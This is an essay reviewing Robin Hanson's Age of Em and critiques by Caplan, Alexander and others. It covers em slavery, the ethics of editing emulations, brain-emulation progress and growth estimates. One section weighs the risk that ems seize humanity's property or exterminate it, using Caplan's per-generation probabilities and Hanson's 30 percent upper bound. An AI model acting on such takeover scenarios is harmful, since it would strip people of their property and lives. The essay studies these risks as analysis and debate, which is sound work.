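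Nineteen judgements by one critic are poor evidence of the book's accuracy, but they are more useful for showing where the dispute lies. Half of the disagreements Hanson counted concern the personality of ems, and the rest are spread across topics such as city size and computer security.

In July, Caplan argued more fully on Econlib that "a large majority of ems" would effectively be slaves. He argued that most humans and their legal systems would have little sympathy for ems. The humans in charge at the start would choose which brains to copy and the conditions the copies woke up in, so they could select docile people. He thinks the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that an owner doesn't know how much they can do, and copying solves that problem. An owner could make a few dozen copies of Ana, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieved, and make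 every later copy match it or suffer.

Caplan calls this a great outcome because he thinks humans would grow rich and ems would feel nothing. Anyone who accepts his economics but thinks ems would be conscious should find it horrifying.

In a comment on that post, McCluskey replied that such tests work only if tasks stay much the same. A typical em runs so fast that it experiences about three years between an owner's daily checks. Other ems would have to supervise it, and McCluskey expects them to feel the empathy that human managers feel for their staff. Caplan's test would work for tax returns, since every copy can do the same one. An owner would learn much less from using it on a researcher, because nobody knows in advance what the best possible discovery would be.

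Hanson made a different reply in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment as ems or be killed against their will. This gives the founders of the first clans some bargaining power. But a promise made before the scan would do little to protect the em if ems are legally property. A dying volunteer might also accept harsh terms, since the alternative is death.

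Caplan and Hanson ended by arguing about the value of docility. On Econlib, Caplan graded Hanson's summary of Caplan's views and wrote that people would treat ems worse than animals, more like videogame characters. He argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to pay for coercion. Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, that docility could be so valuable only if rebellions were frequent and costly. He argued that free workers would have the advantage either way, because frequent rebellion would make slavery expensive and extreme docility would make slaves bad at work that needs initiative.

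Hanson's economic case against slavery is stronger than Caplan allows. Under the wage formula, a free em in the invented example costs 1,020.50 dollars a year and a slave costs 1,000.50, because the owner still has to pay for its hardware and training. Slavery saves about 2 percent, and the saving disappears if slaves do even slightly worse work. Owners would be more tempted to enslave exceptional ems who could charge a large premium, since the owners could keep all of it. But judgement and initiative matter most in those ems, so Hanson's point about motivation is also strongest there. Ems would still need rights to protect them from cruelty that costs an owner nothing.

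### Damaged copies and the rights of emulations

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the chapter just before Hanson's in *Intelligence Unbound*. He covers the treatment of flawed and distressed emulations, the rights of volunteers, and whether emulations should own themselves. Hanson's hopeful claims are about ems that work properly, while Sandberg also worries about ones that don't. He told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". Researchers might have no right to switch them off, and it is unclear whether they could store one and try to make a better version. When in doubt about whether emulations feel anything, he thinks it is better to assume they do.

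A fair judgement of the em world has to include these failures. There could be many, because every new tweak to a mind would need its own trials.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an extreme case in which a company builds an emulation called Emma by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers. She spends the equivalent of several million years in confused processing before she can think coherently. The company then deceives her, erases her memories and alters her values until she is safe to sell. It also finds that she does many office jobs best when she believes she has just had a nap and a nice holiday. The paper cites Hanson's book for this last detail. Emma is not a forecast, and an em copied from one healthy adult could skip most of her early suffering. But any em could be deceived, have its memories erased and have its values altered if its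 owner were free to edit it.

In a 2014 article quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), Sandberg notes that anybody with access to the computer running an emulation could erase or change it, or copy it without leaving a trace. His remedy is strict privacy, along with legal protection or ownership of the hardware, which is in a sense the emulation's body. But Hanson's typical em rents its hardware and has little money left to buy any.

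Chomanski doubts that legal protection would be enough, since the officials enforcing it would be as self-interested as everyone else. He suggests letting emulations pay competing agencies to protect them and switch if the service is bad. This protection also requires spare income. In the invented example, Ana has 20 dollars a year left after paying for her hardware and training, and an em willing to go without protection could undercut her. If the law required every em to buy protection, the cost would become part of the wage.

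The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for giving digital people rights to hold property, make contracts and sue. It also suggests minimum standards for the minds that anyone may create, under which a sentient digital mind should be able to express its interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that it wants to leave its circumstances. An employer who used Ana's reward centres to make refusal unthinkable would break these standards, however happy she was.

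### Contentment by selection

Suppose Ana loves her work, and a firm chose her for that reason. She acquired her tastes at school and in her first job, long before anyone scanned her, and they are as much her own as ever. The firm harmed nobody by choosing her over a lawyer who prefers gardening. Her contentment therefore seems to count in full.

The philosophical dispute over willing servants mostly concerns minds whose makers design their desires. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that such design would violate the autonomy of any AI with moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry especially about minds created wanting to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. One of their examples is Sun Probe,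 a conscious instrument that dives into the sun with immense pleasure and believes it has chosen freely.

Ana differs from Sun Probe because nobody gave her a love of tax law. She would become more like it if her employer tweaked her to remove every competing wish. The objections to willing servitude therefore apply much more strongly to tweaking than to selection.

Firms would select people for what they produce, and someone who works seventy hours a week out of dread may produce as much as someone who enjoys the work. Even people who love their jobs love them as part of a life that includes other things. Hanson's second claim therefore needs evidence that the most productive people are happy, and that they would stay happy if work took up nearly all their time.

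Pleasure given to one em can't make up for harm to another. Bradley and Saad make this point about Emma, whose later versions might have delightful lives while earlier ones suffered. They add that even within one life, a pleasant reward doesn't cancel a wrong, any more than past favours to a colleague excuse punching her. The same reasoning counts against using one em's long retirement to justify the hard lives of a thousand copies, unless all of them are in some sense the same person.

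Forecasts of welfare for digital minds in general are cautiously positive. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey in which experts rated the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. The median was 5 and the mean 4.4, and 20 percent expected a negative result. The question assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, so the answers are weak evidence about copies of people who already had lives and preferences.

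Hanson asks readers who dislike the em future to look at it first from the point of view of its typical residents, and to hear their criticisms of our era. He points out that our ancestors would have been just as disturbed by us. He also grants that readers who reject the em world may be staying true to their core values. Alexander agrees about the ancestors but draws a different conclusion. He thinks people who claim to welcome any future values usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He says his own values may be "provincial and arbitrary" but asks whether he may defend them anyway.

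Hanson's advice is good when the ems could have given a different answer. If Ana can complain, refuse work and change her mind, and she still says her life is good, we should need a strong reason to overrule her. But her approval is no evidence that her life is good if her employer can adjust her until she approves, and that would be true even if she were praising a life we admired.

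## Whether this future is likely

Hanson expects a society much like the one in his book if ems are the first cheap form of human-level AI. A reader can accept this conditional forecast and still doubt that ems will come first. In a passage that Alexander quotes in *Book Review*, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations given his key assumptions, and at least 10 percent without assuming they hold. If the analysis is useful only when the assumptions hold, these figures imply about a one-in-three chance that they do.

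Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, that Hanson puts the chance of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Alexander still thinks Hanson overstates how well anyone can forecast a whole society. He checked 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later, which Hanson cites as a success, and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that send pictures across the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples and an English alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander traces the alphabet prediction to an assumption Hanson often makes too, that people will converge on whatever is most efficient.

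### Ems or other AI first

In 2014 Hanson told io9 that he had estimated when other kinds of AI would arrive by asking experienced researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. He thought emulation might take only about one century.

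He also expected slow progress, arguing that people have inherited "a vast storehouse of tricks" rather than a few general algorithms, so programmers would have to get a million small things right. An emulation copies the tricks without anyone having to know what they are.

Alexander objected that Hanson treated AI and brain scanning unequally. Hanson set aside surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, and relied instead on informal conversations. For brain scanning he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. Hanson also argued that extra research funding brings much less than proportionate progress, but his source was a study of government funding and crop productivity.

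Alexander also doubted that engineers would succeed by copying biology. Cars have no artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' plane didn't flap its wings. Under a later post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a commenter replied to this kind of argument that people used horses long before cars. But no one had to build the horses, and someone would have to build an em. Another commenter argued more convincingly that if a brain consists of a huge number of parts of only a few types, a scan can supply most of the design, and scientists need to understand only the types.

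AI has since advanced far faster than Hanson estimated. At his rate, it would have covered another 3 to 6 percent of the distance in the twelve years after the interview. Language models now do skilled desk work of the kind he expected ems to do, including work on brain simulation. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a preprint about a simulated fly, used Anthropic's model Claude to write portions of the code, produce figures and edit the text. Such models also weaken Hanson's argument about tricks, because they have learned many tricks from human writing, without programmers listing them or anyone scanning a brain.

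### What researchers have emulated

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. Hanson needs emulations in this strict sense because Ana's clients will bring her tax problems she has never seen.

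Zanichelli and colleagues rated models on ten measures, and none scored highly on all ten. The easiest case is the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring map, or connectome, in 1986. Recent models reproduce its zigzag crawl, and others predict its neural activity for about twenty seconds. But the wiring alone doesn't explain how the worm's brain works. When experimenters activated neurons with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

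Checking a model properly requires recordings from a living brain, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025), a post announcing the report, describes whole-brain recording as plausible within a few years for animals with fewer than a million neurons.

Fruit flies are the largest animals for which anyone has a complete map of the central nervous system. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, which covers the male fly's brain and nerve cord. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map contains over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

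Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their strength or delay. In a 2024 model of the fly brain, Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. They set the strength of each link by multiplying the number of connections by a single constant, found by trial and error. Even models this crude can predict how some circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

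Headlines have claimed more than such results support. In March 2026 The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* described a model from the company Eon Systems, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, in a simulated body. Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called it "very much a work-in-progress". After Google's announcement, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could inspect did not run the whole loop from sensation to movement. A fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. He considered running the full loop in an intact connectome an open research problem. The October preprint on the untrained fly connectome reports sensorimotor behaviour, which may be a step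 towards solving it.

Models as large as a human brain are much cruder. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulation with about 100 trillion connections on a supercomputer. Its wiring comes from diffusion imaging, a type of brain scan that traces bundles of fibres but can't show individual connections. The connections never change, because the researchers judged there was too little evidence to model learning across a whole brain. An em built this way would not be any particular person, and it could learn almost nothing on the job.

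The largest sample of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre. Researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about 16,500 dollars for the first worm map to about 100 dollars for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, a human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost per neuron will fall to about one dollar by 2030, which would bring the total down to 86 billion dollars. It names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

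None of this rules out ems within a century, which is all Hanson's timing requires. But they are very unlikely to come before other AI that can do most of the same work. If they come later, the wage argument works against them. In the invented example, an em's hardware costs 1,000 dollars a year, so if another program does Ana's job for 100 dollars, no employer will pay enough to keep her running. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, examines whether emulation could make the arrival of advanced AI safer. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*, the memo's answer is no, partly because emulations would need too much computing power to compete.

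Hanson has continued to defend the scenario. In a 2023 talk for the Foresight Institute, he suggested that the age of ems could begin in the next century, after a transition of less than a decade. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a post in which he expected an economic transition of this kind within "the next few centuries" if past trends continue. Under his post "Why Age of Em Will Happen", a commenter asked what had raised his odds from 5 percent to 80 percent in three years, which suggests that he had become much more confident than he was in the book.

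In the same discussion, Hanson proposed a bet that would start only when renting an em cost about as much as a median human wage, and would end before the economy had doubled ten more times. The bet would test whether ems take over once they are cheap, but not whether other AI takes over first.

### How fast an em economy could grow

Today's world economy doubles about every fifteen years. An em economy that doubled every month, as Hanson assumes, would multiply its output by 4,096 in a year. It could grow this fast mainly because workers would no longer be the scarce input. In a textbook formula in which machines account for a third of output and workers for the rest, doubling the machines alone raises output by 26 percent, while doubling both doubles output. Growth would then depend mostly on how quickly factories could produce copies of themselves and the ems to run them.

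Hanson uses existing machines to estimate how quickly machines could copy themselves. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, he describes 3D printers that can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half were as quick to make, a printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. He also estimates that machine shops and factories take one to three months to make as many machines as they contain.

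The result depends heavily on a few slow parts. If 1 percent of the printer took a thousand times as long to make as the rest, copying it would take about nine weeks. An em economy would also have to double its power stations and chip factories.

Hanson's other argument compares the growth rates of past eras. His slides give these doubling times:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
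|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 225,000 years | |
| Farming | 910 years | 247 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 61 times |

A further speed-up of 61 to 247 times would cut the economy's doubling time to between three months and 22 days. The book's estimate is a week to a month. A month would require a speed-up of about 180 times, which is within that range, but a week would require about 780 times, more than three times the larger of the past jumps. The jump to industry was also a quarter as large as the jump to farming, and if the next one shrank in the same proportion, the economy would double about once a year. Two jumps are too few to tell which pattern to expect, and Hanson himself calls the comparison "only a weak clue".

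Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, and thinks zoning alone could prevent such growth. Even the most welcoming governments have many rules, particularly for technologies that threaten those in power. Natural resources and good locations are scarce, and if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. He would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate, which would mean a doubling time of seven or eight years. In a later post on Econlib, he predicted that the economy would never double in a year, with or without ems.

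In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the em economy too, until some city or nation sees the advantage of lifting it. In a comment on Caplan's review, he added that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to exist. For ems, that means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication, so fewer industries would have to grow at this speed.

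A bottleneck matters more when production relies more heavily on the scarce input. Suppose land can't grow and accounts for 10 percent of output in the textbook formula. If output doubles every month at first, it will double every two months once ems and machines have doubled ten times. If land accounts for 50 percent, doubling will take nearly three years by then. If production needs a fixed amount of something that nobody can replace, growth stops when it runs out. Caplan doesn't show that any bottleneck is this severe. The earlier jumps count against treating today's growth rate as a ceiling, but they give little support to a doubling time as short as a month.

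### Whether humans would survive to enjoy it

Fast growth would make humans who own property rich, if ems let them keep it. Hanson hopes ems would treat humans as we treat retirees. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because of personal ties and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that everyone uses. Ems might have similar ties to humans and share those systems with them. Alexander adds that retired ems would also be slow and have savings to protect, so they would have reason to defend the property of slow, rich people.

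Caplan replied that ems would have too much time to change their minds. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the risk in one human year would be around 40 percent. If the risk is the same for every generation, the chance of at least one seizure (1 − 0.995ⁿ for n generations) reaches 40 percent after about 102 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, one human year contains 1,000 em years, so the number of generations in it depends on how long each one lasts.

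| Length of a generation, in em years | Generations in one calendar year | Risk in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 39% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% |

If em generations are as long as human ones, Caplan's figure for one year is therefore about twice what it should be, and the cumulative risk would take two and a half years to reach 40 percent. Longer generations are also plausible, since ems don't age as bodies do and Hanson thinks their careers could last for centuries. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, but the argument still shows that a risk that looks negligible to each generation of ems could be serious for the humans who live through many of those generations.

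Caplan also argues that if ems were as Hanson describes them, the risk would rise over time. Within a few generations, ems would have their own identity and social networks, while humans would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. But Caplan himself expects employers to select docile ems, which he thinks would leave humans in charge.

Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, least of all for what follows the em era.

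Hanson and Caplan debated in October 2016 at the Soho Forum, a New York debate series. Hanson defended the resolution that "robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages". By Caplan's account on Econlib (2016), Hanson took "dominate" to mean something like being the most important part of the world, so he accepted that tractors already dominate farming and denied that Mark Zuckerberg dominates Facebook. Caplan thought that Hanson's ems would dominate in every sense, including by force. He reported that Hanson eventually admitted a 30 percent chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation.

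Hanson corrected this in the comments, saying he had intended to say "at most, not at least", though he wasn't sure what he had said. The 30 percent is therefore his upper limit, and he gave no best estimate. Even 5 or 10 percent would be a very large risk to take for a comfortable retirement.

### Which conclusions could apply to other AI

One reader of Hanson's blog thought the em mechanism unlikely, but wrote that they thought of its economics whenever they tried to imagine abundant language models. Much of the economics also applies to programs with no human original. The price of Ana's work would fall in the same way if she were such a program, and human wages in the same job would fall with it. Factories that could make workers as fast as machines would remove the same limit on growth. A government that set a minimum price for such work would still have to find hidden copies.

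These conclusions depend on workers being cheap, easy to copy and able to do nearly every job. If AI could do only some jobs, people could still earn wages in the others, and the shortage of human workers there would slow growth. The premium in Hanson's wage formula could also persist, since a company with the only first-rate legal program could charge extra for it until a free one was as good.

Other predictions depend on ems being copies of humans. A program that never tires would gain nothing from spurs. The typical em speed depends partly on how long a human mind stays flexible. Hanson's clans need copies who trust one another, and his teams need workers who care about belonging. Love, leisure and a wish to retire come from the scanned person, and designers of other AI could leave them out.

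The hope that humans will be safe also depends partly on ems having human psychology. An AI with no personal ties to humans and no expectation of retiring would have less reason to protect retirees' property. It might also lack the group loyalty that Caplan thinks would turn human-like ems against us.
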